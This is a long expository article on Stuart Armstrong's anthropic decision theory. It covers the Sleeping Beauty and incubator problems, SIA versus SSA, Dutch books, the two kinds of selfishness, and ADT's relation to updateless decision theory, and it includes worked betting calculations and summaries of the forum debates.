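# Anthropic Decision Theory: Stuart Armstrong's approach to choosing under uncertainty about who and where one is

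## The Sleeping Beauty problem and why a probability does not settle what to do

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) is a proposal for how an agent should act when it does not know which of several copies or observers it is. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set it out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011), posted to the preprint server arXiv that October. Six posts on the forum LessWrong followed in the first week of November, beginning with *Anthropic decision theory I* (2011). Armstrong revised the paper in September 2017, and the institute published the new version as a report under the same title.

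A problem is anthropic, or self-locating, when the person facing it has to reason from the fact that she exists, or is unsure who, where or when she is. Most writers on such problems ask what probabilities she should assign. Armstrong asks what she should do, and tries to answer using things that every party to the dispute accepts: the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, her utility function (how good each outcome is by her own standards), and the fact that identical copies will make the same decision.

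### One coin, one or two awakenings

The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin fell heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. If it fell tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan in advance, but nobody tells her what day it is when she wakes. What probability should she then give to heads?

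In the incubator variant, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a coin toss decides whether one person or two identical people come into existence, each in a separate, identical room. The arithmetic is the same, with rooms in place of days. But there is no Sunday and no original Beauty, so no earlier person could have made a plan for everyone who later wakes up.

People who answer 1/2 ("halfers") usually rely on the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, Beauty gives each world she could be in its non-anthropic probability, which is the probability an outsider would give it, and then treats herself as a random member of her reference class within that world. Here the reference class is all of her awakenings in the experiment. The coin was fair and she always expected to wake at least once, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. It is certainly Monday if the coin landed heads, and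 Monday and Tuesday are equally likely if it landed tails, so Monday gets 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 and Tuesday gets 1/4.

"Thirders" rely on the self-indication assumption (SIA), on which Beauty reasons as if someone had picked her at random from all the observers she might be, across all the possible worlds. There are three of these: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails. An outsider would give each of these awakenings the same chance, 1/2, of taking place, and from the inside they are indistinguishable, so each gets 1/3. Heads comes out at 1/3, tails at 2/3, Monday at 2/3 and Tuesday at 1/3. (Bostrom's own terminology differs: Armstrong's SIA is what he called SIA and SSA combined.)

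SIA has the practical advantage of giving the same answer for any reference class that includes every state the observer might be in. SSA can give very different answers for different classes, and it doesn't specify which class to use. Armstrong later connects this choice with the question of whom Beauty cares about.

Each side also has an intuition that the other must give up. Suppose the experimenters tell Beauty that it is Monday. Heads now seems to have probability 1/2, as with any fair coin, and SIA gives that result, since (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2. Under SSA the same update gives (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3, so a Beauty who began at 1/2 must now favour heads. To keep 1/2 both before and after the news, she would have to change the standard rule for updating on evidence, as some authors have proposed.

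### What Beauty would pay for a coupon

Suppose someone offers Beauty a coupon at each awakening that pays £1 if the coin fell tails, and she wants to maximise her total winnings from the experiment. The highest price she will pay for the coupon would seem to reveal how probable she thinks tails is.

A probability does not settle whether she should buy the coupon, because in the tails world she faces two purchase decisions, and decision theorists disagree about whether she should count both. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected effects. Buying a coupon today does not cause her to buy one on the other day, so the result of that day is fixed and does not affect the comparison. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news. Since she has the same information and the same mind at both awakenings, buying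 now is strong evidence that she buys on the other day too, which doubles the gain in the tails world.

If the price is £x, she loses £x on her one purchase in the heads world and gains £(1 − x) on each purchase in the tails world. The highest price she should pay is the x at which the expected gain is zero.

| Decision theory | Probability of tails | Expected gain from buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
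| Causal | 1/2 (SSA) | 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x | £1/2 |
| Causal | 2/3 (SIA) | 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x | £2/3 |
| Evidential | 1/2 (SSA) | 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x | £2/3 |
| Evidential | 2/3 (SIA) | 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x | £4/5 |

Someone who watches Beauty pay 66p and refuse at 67p cannot tell whether she is a causal thirder or an evidential halfer. Knowing her probability would not be enough to predict her limit either, because a halfer might stop at 50p or at 66p. The other two combinations of probability and decision theory do worse financially. At 75p an evidential thirder still buys, losing 75p on heads and gaining 50p on tails, an average loss of 12.5p each time the experiment runs. At 60p a causal halfer refuses, although buying would have lost 60p on heads and made 80p on tails. Causal thirders and evidential halfers therefore both do better on this bet, even though they assign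 different probabilities to heads.

### Frequencies, calibration and Dutch books

Armstrong concludes from this that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. He argues that the usual reasons for having probabilities at all no longer hold when a problem involves copies or amnesia.

Repeating the experiment would not settle the dispute between thirders and halfers, because the frequency of correct guesses depends on whether we count people or runs. In a million runs of the incubator, about 1.5 million people come into existence. If all of them guess tails, about a million, or two thirds, are right. But if we score each run as right or wrong, guessing tails succeeds half the time, no better than guessing heads. Thirders answer that we should count awakenings because Beauty forms her belief at an awakening. They may be right, but halfers dispute that awakenings are the right thing to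 count.

Treating probability as a degree of belief leaves the same ambiguity. A well-calibrated forecaster who says "1/2" expects to be wrong half the time, which in Beauty's case could mean in half of her statements or in half of the trials. Armstrong adds that our sense of what "I" should expect to see evolved without duplication, merging or amnesia drugs, so there is little reason to trust it here. Cox's theorem, which shows that any consistent measure of uncertainty must behave like a probability, constrains how Beauty updates but does not determine her starting probabilities.

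A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when it is offered, that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock built one against halfers in 2004, and *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) gives the numbers. On Sunday the bookie sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. At every awakening he sells her one that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. A causal halfer regards each bet as fair, but she loses 5 either way, because on heads she spends 25 and gets back 20, and on tails she wakes twice, spends 35 and gets back 30.

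Kai Draper and Joel Pust replied in 2008 that an evidential halfer avoids the sure loss. On waking, she calculates that taking the second bet would lose her 20 on tails and win her 10 on heads, so she declines it. In 2010 Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to such sure losses.

Armstrong objects that arguments of this kind rest on an unstated assumption about how much the copies value one another. He is right about Hitchcock's book. In the tails world, Sunday's Beauty gains 15, Monday's loses 10 and Tuesday's loses 10. The sure loss of 5 appears only if we add the three results. Adding them is natural for one woman with one bank balance, but much less so for two strangers whom an incubator has just created. A Beauty who on waking cares only about that day's winnings does not face a guaranteed loss.

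Conitzer's own Dutch book is a harder test because it works against evidential decision theorists whether they are halfers or thirders. In his variant, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. There are four equally likely sequences: white-grey, white-black, black-white and black-grey. Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three of the sequences contain a white room, each exactly once, so halfers and thirders should both assign 1/3 to each of them, and therefore 2/3 to the second coin having landed on "opposite".

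The bookie offers two bets:

- Before the experiment, a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin says "grey".
- At each awakening in a white or black room, a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin says "opposite".

If Beauty accepts every bet she is offered, she loses 2 however the coin lands. On "grey" she pays 44 and receives 42, and on "opposite" she pays 68 and receives 66. Everyone accepts the first bet, because it costs 20 and has an expected payout of 21. A causal decision theorist in the white room rejects the second, because it costs 24 and has an expected payout of only 2/3 × 33 = 22. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she accepts in the white room, she would also accept in the black room, since the two colours are symmetrical. She would then gain 9 twice on "opposite" and lose 24 on "grey", for an expected gain of 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She therefore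 accepts the second bet as well, which guarantees her an overall loss of 2.

Conitzer attributes her mistake to a biased sample. Seeing white rules out the black-grey sequence, the one case where accepting in a black room loses money, so she counts only the black-room purchases that make money. She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this hard to take seriously, because if we see Kim being kind to someone standing on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. The bookie does not cheat, since he needs to know only the colour of the room, which Beauty also knows. She still loses if he tells her his whole strategy beforehand.

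This result is partly awkward for Armstrong, who writes that evidential halfers "generally" act like causal thirders. Conitzer shows that the match can fail when different awakenings come with different information. But the Dutch book does not refute Armstrong's claim about what copies value. When Conitzer retells the story with two separate women, one for the white rooms and one for the black, he has to stipulate that they bet from a joint account which both want to maximise. Without some such stipulation, nobody suffers the sure loss. Because the credences in this case are not in dispute, the loss counts against a decision theory and does not help settle the argument between halfers and thirders.

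A second paper by Conitzer (2015), *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, makes the general point without a coin. Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she does so once, nothing for twice and $100 for three times. If a causal Beauty assumes that her other two choices match each other, she gains $100 by pressing Right now, whether those choices are Left or Right. So she presses Right every time and collects $100, although pressing Left every time would have brought $200. Nobody disagrees about the probabilities in this game. Conitzer also proves that causal thirders maximise their expected payout, as judged beforehand, whenever each awakening's act adds its own amount to the total, but he does not conclude that thirders are therefore right.

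### Dividing the responsibility

Armstrong gives another reason why probabilities do not settle decisions. *Anthropics* (2016) argues that the field overemphasizes anthropic probabilities and neglects other factors, including whether the copies regard themselves as acting together. In an example from the 2011 paper, a policy passes only if every copy of Beauty votes for it. The copies are identical, so they will all vote the same way. Each can take total responsibility for the result, because the policy would have failed without her vote, or divided responsibility, in which case each of two voters counts herself responsible for half of it.

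Suppose a policy brings £90 to a shared cause if the coin fell tails and costs it £100 if heads. A thirder who divides responsibility computes 2/3 × £45 − 1/3 × £100, and a halfer who takes total responsibility computes 1/2 × £90 − 1/2 × £100. Both expect a small loss. They agree about every such policy, because SIA doubles the weight of the tails world and dividing responsibility halves it again. Armstrong argues that if their beliefs never lead to different actions, "SIA!" and "SSA!" are empty slogans.

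Armstrong calls divided responsibility the causal position and total responsibility the evidential one. The first label is imprecise, because a causal decision theorist who takes the other copy's "yes" as given should conclude that her own vote makes the whole difference, not half of it.

The LessWrong commenter lackofcheese objected to the idea because decision theory is about achieving one's goals and should not apportion credit or blame. The commenter also gave a counterexample to the equivalence, in which two coins are tossed. If both land heads, three Beauties are created, one each in Rooms 1, 2 and 3. Each of the other three outcomes creates only one Beauty, in a different room for each outcome. A sign in each room truthfully rules out one of the other two rooms, chosen at random. Each Beauty picks a coupon for a charity, and it pays only if all of them pick the same one. Coupon A pays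 $12 if both coins land heads and nothing otherwise. Coupon B pays $6 if both land heads and $2.40 otherwise.

With SIA, the probability of two heads is 1/2. If Beauty divides responsibility by three, A is worth $2.00 and B $2.20, so she picks B. With SSA, the commenter reasoned, the sign rules out one of the four equally likely worlds, so the probability of two heads is 1/3. Under total responsibility, A is then worth $4.00 and B $3.60, so she picks A, even though the two pairings of probability and responsibility were supposed to be equivalent.

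Armstrong answered that the SSA figure should be 1/4. Before reading the sign, Beauty divides the 1/4 probability of two heads equally among three possible positions, giving each 1/12. The sign rules out one of those positions and one of the three single-Beauty worlds, leaving 1/6 against 1/2. A is then worth $3.00 and B $3.30, so the two methods agree again. B is also the better choice on the odds before the coins are tossed. lackofcheese asked why Beauty could not leave the excluded people out of her reference class from the start and get 1/3. Armstrong conceded that she could. He said this was the old reference class problem, and the reason he had favoured SIA when he thought anthropic probabilities meant something. He added that with the narrower class, the share of responsibility would no longer be a third. Dividing by two instead makes A worth $3.00 and B $2.70, which matches lackofcheese's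 SSA answer, but both methods now pick A, the worse coupon.

The equivalence therefore holds only if the divisor follows the reference class. lackofcheese complained that this makes it trivial, because any probability can yield any decision if the value of each world can be rescaled freely enough. Three people share the decision in the two-heads world, whatever their signs rule out. Armstrong largely accepted this, and said he preferred ADT because the people who cannot tell themselves apart can differ from the people who decide together. He did not accept that Beauty must still have a correct probability for what she is about to see. He suggested a case in which someone is copied ten times, and nine copies are shown one thing and the tenth another. The obvious chance of seeing what the tenth copy sees is 10%, but a person who counts identical copies as a single person might say 50%.

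## How identical copies decide, and why it depends on what they value

Armstrong's theory replaces both the anthropic probability and the share of responsibility with a single rule. An agent identifies every decision that is bound to match her own, chooses as if she controlled all of them, and weights the results by the non-anthropic probabilities of the worlds. Beauty, offered a coupon that pays £1 on tails, therefore compares buying at every awakening with refusing at every awakening, with heads and tails each at 1/2. Because everyone uses the same probabilities, any difference in the price they will pay must come from what they value.

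### Three principles

Armstrong defends the rule with three principles, which the 2017 version calls anthropic diachronic consistency, irrelevant outside details and irrelevant inside details.

Anthropic diachronic consistency means that an agent can commit her future selves to a decision, even if they will not know which copy they are. The usual argument for consistency over time applies here: if Beauty's choices will change predictably, a trader can sell her something today and buy it back for less tomorrow. In the original problem, Beauty therefore works out on Sunday what she wants her later selves to pay, and they pay it.

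A commenter on *Anthropic Decision Theory III* objected that the woken Beauty has information that Sunday's Beauty lacks, so she might reasonably choose differently. In his paper, Armstrong addresses this by applying the principle to conditional decisions, rules of the form "if I learn this, I will do that", which Sunday's Beauty can choose before she has the later information.

In the incubator problem, no Beauty exists before the experiment begins. But under the principle of irrelevant outside details, how a situation arose does not matter if it makes no difference to the options and aims of the people in it. We may therefore add an imaginary earlier Beauty and ask what she would have wanted. In 2011 Armstrong put the idea differently, claiming that identical copies with the same preferences decide as if they were one agent controlling them all. He admitted that some readers would find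 this too strong, since adding or removing copies is what seems to matter in anthropic problems.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 LessWrong post, objects that a loss which looks certain before the experiment doesn't count against an agent who was never in a position to see it from there. The post draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden, who holds that the stages of one person's life are related much as separate people are. Separate people can predictably harm one another without any of them being irrational, and on this view so can separate stages. Nor does an agent need to be bound by a plan that nobody made. The post does accept commitments that an agent has actually made, so its objection has much more force against the step from Sunday's Beauty to the incubator than against Beauty herself, who exists and can make a plan.

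The last principle, irrelevant inside details, covers people who do not share a goal. If two situations have the same worlds with the same number of people in each, the same possible joint decisions, and the same utility for each person under each joint decision, people should make the same decisions in both. Armstrong needs this principle only for selfish agents. Diachronic consistency is enough for the other agents in the original problem, and the principle of irrelevant outside details extends those results to the incubator problem.

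### Prices for copies who want the same thing

Suppose first that Beauty is a non-indexical agent, who cares about a cause and not about anyone's welfare, including her own. The cause can be good or bad, and Armstrong's examples are hugging sick orphans and drowning kittens. If the coin lands tails, the money from both purchases goes to the cause, so the tails result counts double.

Total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of welfare, reach the same price by different reasoning. On tails, two buyers each gain £(1 − x). This works even if Beauty is not altruistic towards the whole world. She can want the chocolate bar for herself rather than for Snow White, as long as she does not mind which Beauty gets it.

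If the copies are the only people who count, the second purchase adds nothing for average utilitarians, because two people who each gain £(1 − x) have an average gain of £(1 − x). In the table, Ω is the number of other people whose welfare counts toward the average but is not affected by the bet. The highest price is the x at which the heads and tails columns, each multiplied by 1/2, add up to zero.

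| What Beauty cares about | Result of buying on heads | Result of buying on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause | −x | 2(1 − x) | £2/3 |
| Total welfare | −x | 2(1 − x) | £2/3 |
| Average welfare of the copies | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Average welfare, with Ω others | −x/(1 + Ω) | 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) | £2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω) |

With no outsiders, the last formula gives 1/2. With ten, it gives 22/34, or about 0.647, and as Ω grows it approaches 2/3. When there are many outsiders, adding one more copy hardly changes the number we divide by, so the gains of two copies nearly add up.

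The self-sampling assumption behaves the same way when its reference class grows. If the class includes the Ω outsiders, the chance that a random member is a Beauty in the experiment is 1/(1 + Ω) on heads and 2/(2 + Ω) on tails. A Beauty who finds herself in the experiment then assigns tails a probability of 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), which equals the average utilitarian's price. In Armstrong's version, choosing a reference class becomes choosing whose welfare to average, and people can reasonably differ about that because it is a question of values.

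The prices also depend on whether winnings accumulate. Armstrong imagines a non-indexical Beauty who receives her winnings as textbooks, must read them at once, and uses the knowledge for her cause a week later. If the coin lands tails, the amnesia drug erases what she read on Monday. She keeps one day's learning whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she pays only 1/2, even though her goal is still impersonal.

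*Against Self-Location* (2024) gives an independent example without a coin. Five copies of a person lie in comas for a year. Each randomly receives one of the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and a daily amount of food proportional to it. On waking, before they can notice their own size, all five must place the same bet on the number they received. If they want to maximize their total winnings, they should bet on 1, since two of them will be right. If they instead weight each copy's winnings by its body mass, and the copy with 10 is more than twice as heavy as a copy with 1, they should bet on 10. An observer who saw only the bets might conclude that copies with different aims disagreed about which of the five they were likely to be.

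### Selfish copies in 2011

The copies so far have agreed about what would be a good outcome, but two strangers in an incubator may care only about themselves, which leaves no shared goal for a single controlling agent to pursue. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, nonetheless gave them a price of 1/2, by analogy with average utilitarians. A selfish person who buys loses £x on heads and gains £(1 − x) on tails, and doesn't care what the other person wins. An average utilitarian's utility changes by the same amounts, so the principle of irrelevant inside details, which that paper called the isomorphic decisions axiom, implies that the two should pay the same.

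A causal decision theorist will not accept that the two cases are alike, because she counts only the effects of her own purchase. If she is an average utilitarian, buying on tails raises the average by only (1 − x)/2, whereas if she is selfish, it raises her utility by the full 1 − x. If the probability of tails is 1/2, she would pay up to 1/3 as an average utilitarian and up to 1/2 if selfish. Armstrong answers by treating the copies as computer programs. Identical deterministic programs produce identical outputs from identical inputs, so a copy is right to expect the others to choose as she does. But the causal decision theorist can agree that the copies' choices will match and still deny that this is a reason to buy. The reply will mainly persuade people who already think she should take the match into account.

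The LessWrong commenter Manfred criticized the axiom, which at first did not require the two situations to have the same worlds. Suppose a second coin puts the two tails people into separate worlds, so that one person exists after heads-heads, nobody after heads-tails, and one person after each of the tails outcomes. Each individual's possible winnings are the same as before, but an average utilitarian will now pay up to 2/3. Armstrong responded by requiring both situations to have the same worlds with the same numbers of people. This blocks the counterexample, but it also shows how much depends on how people are divided into worlds.

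Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory (in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything), asked what a selfish Beauty should do if she learns that she is in Room 1 and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Armstrong calculated that before hearing the news she would commit herself to paying up to $2/3. If the ticket's price is x, she would gain 1 − x on heads, and on tails there is only half a chance that she would be the one in Room 1 who has to pay. After hearing the news, she no longer cares about the person in Room 2, so she would count the full loss of x on tails and pay only up to $1/2. The news changes her preferences as well as her information, and a trader can exploit the change unless she has made a binding commitment beforehand.

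Wei Dai then offered a case without any copying. We pull 100 people off the street, toss a coin, tell 99 of them how it landed and tell the other one the opposite. If you are selfish and hear "heads", you would obviously pay anything below 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Armstrong replied that his theory gives that answer, because an average utilitarian counts all 100 people. If everyone who hears "heads" buys a ticket at price x, 99 people gain 1 − x on heads and one person loses x on tails, so buying is worthwhile when x is below 0.99.

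But Wei Dai thought the incubator answer averaged only over the people who might be "me", who in this case are the people who heard "heads". Their average gain is 1 − x on heads and their average loss is x on tails, which gives a price of 50 cents. An agent that reasons this way would never change its betting odds unless the evidence ruled out a world completely, so in an infinite universe where every observation occurs somewhere, it would never learn anything. Armstrong's first thought was that the calculation should reflect that people are far more likely to hear "heads" when the coin landed heads, and the two agreed to continue in private. Averaging over all 100 people does give the sensible price, but it doesn't explain why a selfish person should care about that average.

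### The gnome in the empty cell

Three years later, Beluga (2014), in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, argued that the selfish price should be 2/3. In the argument, there are two cells, each with a gnome who is there before a coin is tossed. On heads, one cell chosen at random gets a human, and on tails both do. Each gnome adopts the goal of the human who appears in its cell. The gnome exists however the coin lands, so seeing a human is ordinary evidence and raises no anthropic problem. A human is twice as likely to appear in its cell on tails as on heads, so a gnome that sees one should give tails a probability of 2/3 and advise a selfish human to pay up to 2/3. According to the argument, the human has no reason to ignore this advice.

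The same reasoning gives the wrong advice to altruists. After updating the probability of tails to 2/3, a total utilitarian's gnome counts two purchases on tails and recommends paying up to 4/5. lackofcheese traced the mistake to how the gnome treats the case where its cell is empty. A total utilitarian human cares about the money lost on heads whichever cell the loser is in. A gnome who cares only if a human appears in its own cell ignores half of those losses, so its expected gain is 1/4(0) + 1/4(−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x), which is zero at x = 4/5. If the gnome also cares about the loss when its own cell is empty, the first term becomes 1/4(−x) and the break-even price falls to 2/3.

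A human should therefore follow a gnome's advice only if the two value every possible world alike, including worlds where that human never exists. lackofcheese argued that selfish humans and their gnomes meet this condition, because both are indifferent to a world in which the human does not exist. The expected gain is 1/4(0) + 1/4(−x) + 1/2(1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4, so the highest price is 2/3. The condition also explains why the 2011 analogy fails, since an average utilitarian does care about a world that contains only someone else.

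Armstrong tried several solutions. In one, each gnome adopts the goal of the nearest human, so the gnome in the empty cell shares the loss and the price falls to 1/2. lackofcheese objected that a selfish human would have no reason to listen to a gnome whose advice reflects losses the human does not care about. Armstrong also modelled selfishness as an equal mixture of total utilitarianism and hatred of the other copy, which cancels the other copy's winnings and again gives a price of 1/2. Beluga replied that the mixture works only if the total utilitarian cares about others solely in worlds where she exists, and that such a person would pay 4/5.

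Armstrong later suggested dropping the gnomes, and conceded that turning everyone from average utilitarians into selfish people changes how they value worlds where they don't exist. He began to suspect that this was really the problem of personal identity. Beluga was moving toward a similar view from the opposing side. Playing devil's advocate, Beluga imagined an egoist who feels no closer to the person who might have been in the same cell had the coin landed differently than to the person now in the next cell, and suggested that such an egoist might decide like an average utilitarian and pay at most 1/2.

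### Two ways to be selfish

Armstrong's answer, first given on LessWrong in October 2014 and later included in the 2017 paper, is that "selfish" can describe more than one set of preferences. The tails world contains two people, whom we can call Jack and Roger. On heads, only one of them exists, in Room 1.

If Jack is physically selfish, he cares about this particular person, Jack. If the incubator creates Roger instead, Jack doesn't exist, so nothing that happens matters to him. His expected gain is 1/4(−x) + 1/4(0) + 1/2(1 − x), and he pays up to 2/3, as Beluga and lackofcheese said. If Jack is psychologically selfish, he cares about whoever has his mind. Roger is an exact copy, so Jack cares as much about a world with only Roger in it as a world with only Jack. His expected gain is 1/2(−x) + 1/2(1 − x) = 1/2 − x, and he pays up to 1/2, as Armstrong had said in 2011.

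The table gives Jack's utility under each kind of selfishness. On tails, both people exist, one in each room.

| Coin and choice | Physical, Jack in Room 1 | Physical, Roger in Room 1 | Psychological, Jack in Room 1 | Psychological, Roger in Room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, buy | −x | 0 | −x | −x |
| Heads, refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, buy | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Tails, refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

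The two kinds of selfishness differ only in how much Jack values a purchase that Roger makes in a world without Jack. In ordinary life nobody has to settle this. Each of us has one body and one stream of memories, so both kinds recommend the same actions, and we have never had to decide which one we mean by "selfish".

Armstrong extends this to personal identity in general. He asks whether I care about some future person the way I care about myself, rather than whether that person is me. A psychologically selfish person would step into a teleporter that scans her, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original, while a physically selfish person might refuse.

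Armstrong treats an old puzzle about memory the same way. A student pays a library fine, the lawyer she becomes remembers paying it, and the old woman she becomes later remembers the law career but not the fine. If identity consists in memory, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman, which is a contradiction. If we consider only whom each of them cares about, the student can value all three while the old woman values only herself and the lawyer. This may be inelegant, but it is not contradictory. Armstrong suspects that we believe in a deeper fact of identity because evolution gave us strong concern for the one future body that carries our genes and that our present choices affect most.

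One commenter thought this was hasty, because one extension of "selfish" might fit our concept better than the other. People who agree that sparrows and crows are birds may argue when they first see a penguin, but their argument doesn't show that there is no right answer about penguins. The commenter's point seems right, and Armstrong's table does not rule it out. The table shows that both sets of preferences are coherent, so we cannot choose between them using decision theory alone.

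### A halfer who knows he will change his mind

lackofcheese had a further objection, aimed at one way of arriving at 1/2. Suppose that in any world I value my own happiness, averaged over all the people there who might be me for all I can tell. Before I know my name, that gives one averaged gain on tails against one loss on heads, and I pay up to 1/2. Now I learn that I am Jack. Jack exists in the whole of the tails world but in only half of the heads cases, so I should pay up to 2/3. If I had learned that I was Roger, I would also have gone up to 2/3. I know that I am one or the other, so why am I turning down coupons at 55p?

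Armstrong replied that these preferences are not a consistent way of valuing worlds because they combine two incompatible parts. They average over people, as a halfer does, but ignore worlds where the agent doesn't exist, as a thirder does. lackofcheese pointed out that SSA also ignores worlds where the observer doesn't exist. Armstrong answered that if this makes SSA incoherent, that counts against SSA. The psychological selfishness in the table avoids the objection if Jack still treats Roger's loss on heads as his own after learning his name. It is unclear whether many people would still feel that way once they learned their names.

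The exchange left open how a selfish person should value a world that contains several people who all count as her. lackofcheese noted that she could add up their welfare, which leads to 2/3, or average it, which leads to 1/2, and distrusted the averaging. Armstrong defended averaging with the example of an uploaded mind that runs on many computers in perfect step as it eats a chocolate bar and then stubs its toe. Suppose the number of computers can change from moment to moment. If the upload adds up welfare, it should pay to have more computers running during the chocolate and fewer during the stubbed toe, even though it will never notice any difference, whereas if it averages, it should not pay.

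### Whether selfish values fit at all

Wei Dai doubts that either kind of selfishness settles the matter for people like us. Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) describes three ways to build a selfish agent. It could value its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward. It could have fixed preferences over whole worlds that include a detailed description of itself from the start. Or it could begin by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

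Only the agent with the built-in description fits updateless decision theory, because the other two would want to rewrite themselves. But humans are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves. A commenter replied that a brain needs only a pointer, such as "whoever this brain belongs to", just as a memory address refers to data in a computer without describing it. This explains how a brain can single out its owner, but it is less clear that it helps with the incubator, where Jack and Roger have the same pointer and it refers to a different person for each.

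Even if humans could convert their selfish values into fixed ones, Wei Dai is unsure that they should. They might freeze their current values, or they might decide it was a mistake to let experience narrow their concern and return to their earlier values. Someone who returned to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish. In the 2024 discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Wei Dai reported being in essentially the same position as in 2011, still not knowing which option to choose.

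## Linked decisions between different agents, and updateless decision theory

Jack and Roger can rely on deciding alike because they are exact copies. Each knows that the other will reason as he does, knows that the other knows this, and so on. This reasoning fails once they differ, since even a small difference in taste can lead them to different choices. They may also disagree about how to divide what they gain by cooperating. Exact copies avoid this disagreement because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense when both follow the same strategy.

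Armstrong imagines a mystical brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. A causal decision theorist would refuse the brand, because taking it would bind her without causing anyone else to take it. But if the agents had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want all of them to have it. No such brand exists, but people who can commit to a course of action may get the same benefit.

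### Beliefs that make themselves true

Armstrong replaces the brand with a linking, a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach. "We will decide alike" and "we will decide oppositely" are both linkings. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the two examples differ. Suppose two prisoners each get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both believe they will decide alike, each expects 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so both cooperate and their belief turns out to be true. If they instead believe they will decide oppositely, each expects 0 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. Both then defect, which makes their belief false.

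Armstrong defines an ADT agent as one that implements a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises its expected utility given that linking, using the non-anthropic probabilities of the worlds. For exact copies this gives the prices already derived, but the definition also covers agents who differ.

Armstrong again uses the coupon that pays £1 on tails, for which non-indexical Beauties pay up to £2/3. Each Beauty now has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. She gets nothing from another Beauty's pleasure in it. According to Armstrong, this linking always confirms itself: if the price is below £2/3 or above £(2/3 + 5/100), about 71.7p, the two will decide alike. Both buy below the lower limit and both refuse above the upper one.

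The upper limit is higher than it needs to be. If everyone buys at price x, a Beauty who likes the colour expects to gain 1/2(−x + 0.05) + 1/2(2(1 − x) + 0.05), since she enjoys one coupon whichever way the coin lands. This gain is zero at x = 0.70. Getting 71.7p requires counting the 5p for both purchases on tails, which contradicts the assumption that she doesn't care about the other Beauty's enjoyment. Armstrong's linking is still self-confirming, but the Beauties could extend it down to 70p.

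At prices between 66.7p and 70p, the two Beauties cannot rely on the belief that they will decide alike. If both hold it at a price of 69p, a Beauty who is indifferent to the colour expects to lose 3.5p and refuses, while one who likes it expects to gain 1.5p and buys. On tails their tastes differ half the time, so one buys, the other refuses, and the belief is false. If they drop the belief, each counts only her own purchase, for which even a Beauty who likes the colour would pay no more than 55p. Both then refuse, so they do decide alike, but only because neither assumed they would.

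Armstrong would like to cover this range too, perhaps with linkings that are likely but not certain. He leaves this for later work because Beauties with different tastes would prefer different linkings, and it is unclear whether they should choose one before or after learning their tastes.

There can also be several self-confirming linkings. Causal decision theory amounts to one of them, the belief that "the other agent will choose as if our decisions were independent". Two prisoners who believe this both defect, which confirms the belief. Both would do better by cooperating, but in other cases no linking is best for everyone. In the game "Bach or Stravinsky", which *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) describes, Alexis prefers Bach and Beverley prefers Stravinsky, but they get nothing unless they choose the same concert. If they believe only that they will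 choose alike, Alexis picks Bach, Beverley picks Stravinsky, and they end up at different concerts. "We will both choose Bach" and "we will both choose Stravinsky" would each be self-confirming, and ADT does not determine which they should adopt.

ADT is therefore incomplete without an agreed method of dividing gains. Armstrong assumes that one exists and sets the problem aside, since it does not arise for Sleeping Beauty. For this reason, the 2017 paper presents the general theory as practical and not normative. Armstrong claims that agents who follow it can secure certain gains, but not that it is the ideal decision theory.

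### The relation to updateless decision theory

In *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”* (2017), Armstrong described ADT as basically a piece of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) for anthropic problems, which he could justify with generally fewer and more natural assumptions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) states the two versions of UDT. Under UDT 1.0, an agent that observes o picks the action a with the highest E(u | my policy at o is a), where u is its utility and E is the expectation under its original probabilities, without updating on o. Under UDT 1.1, it picks the whole policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π).

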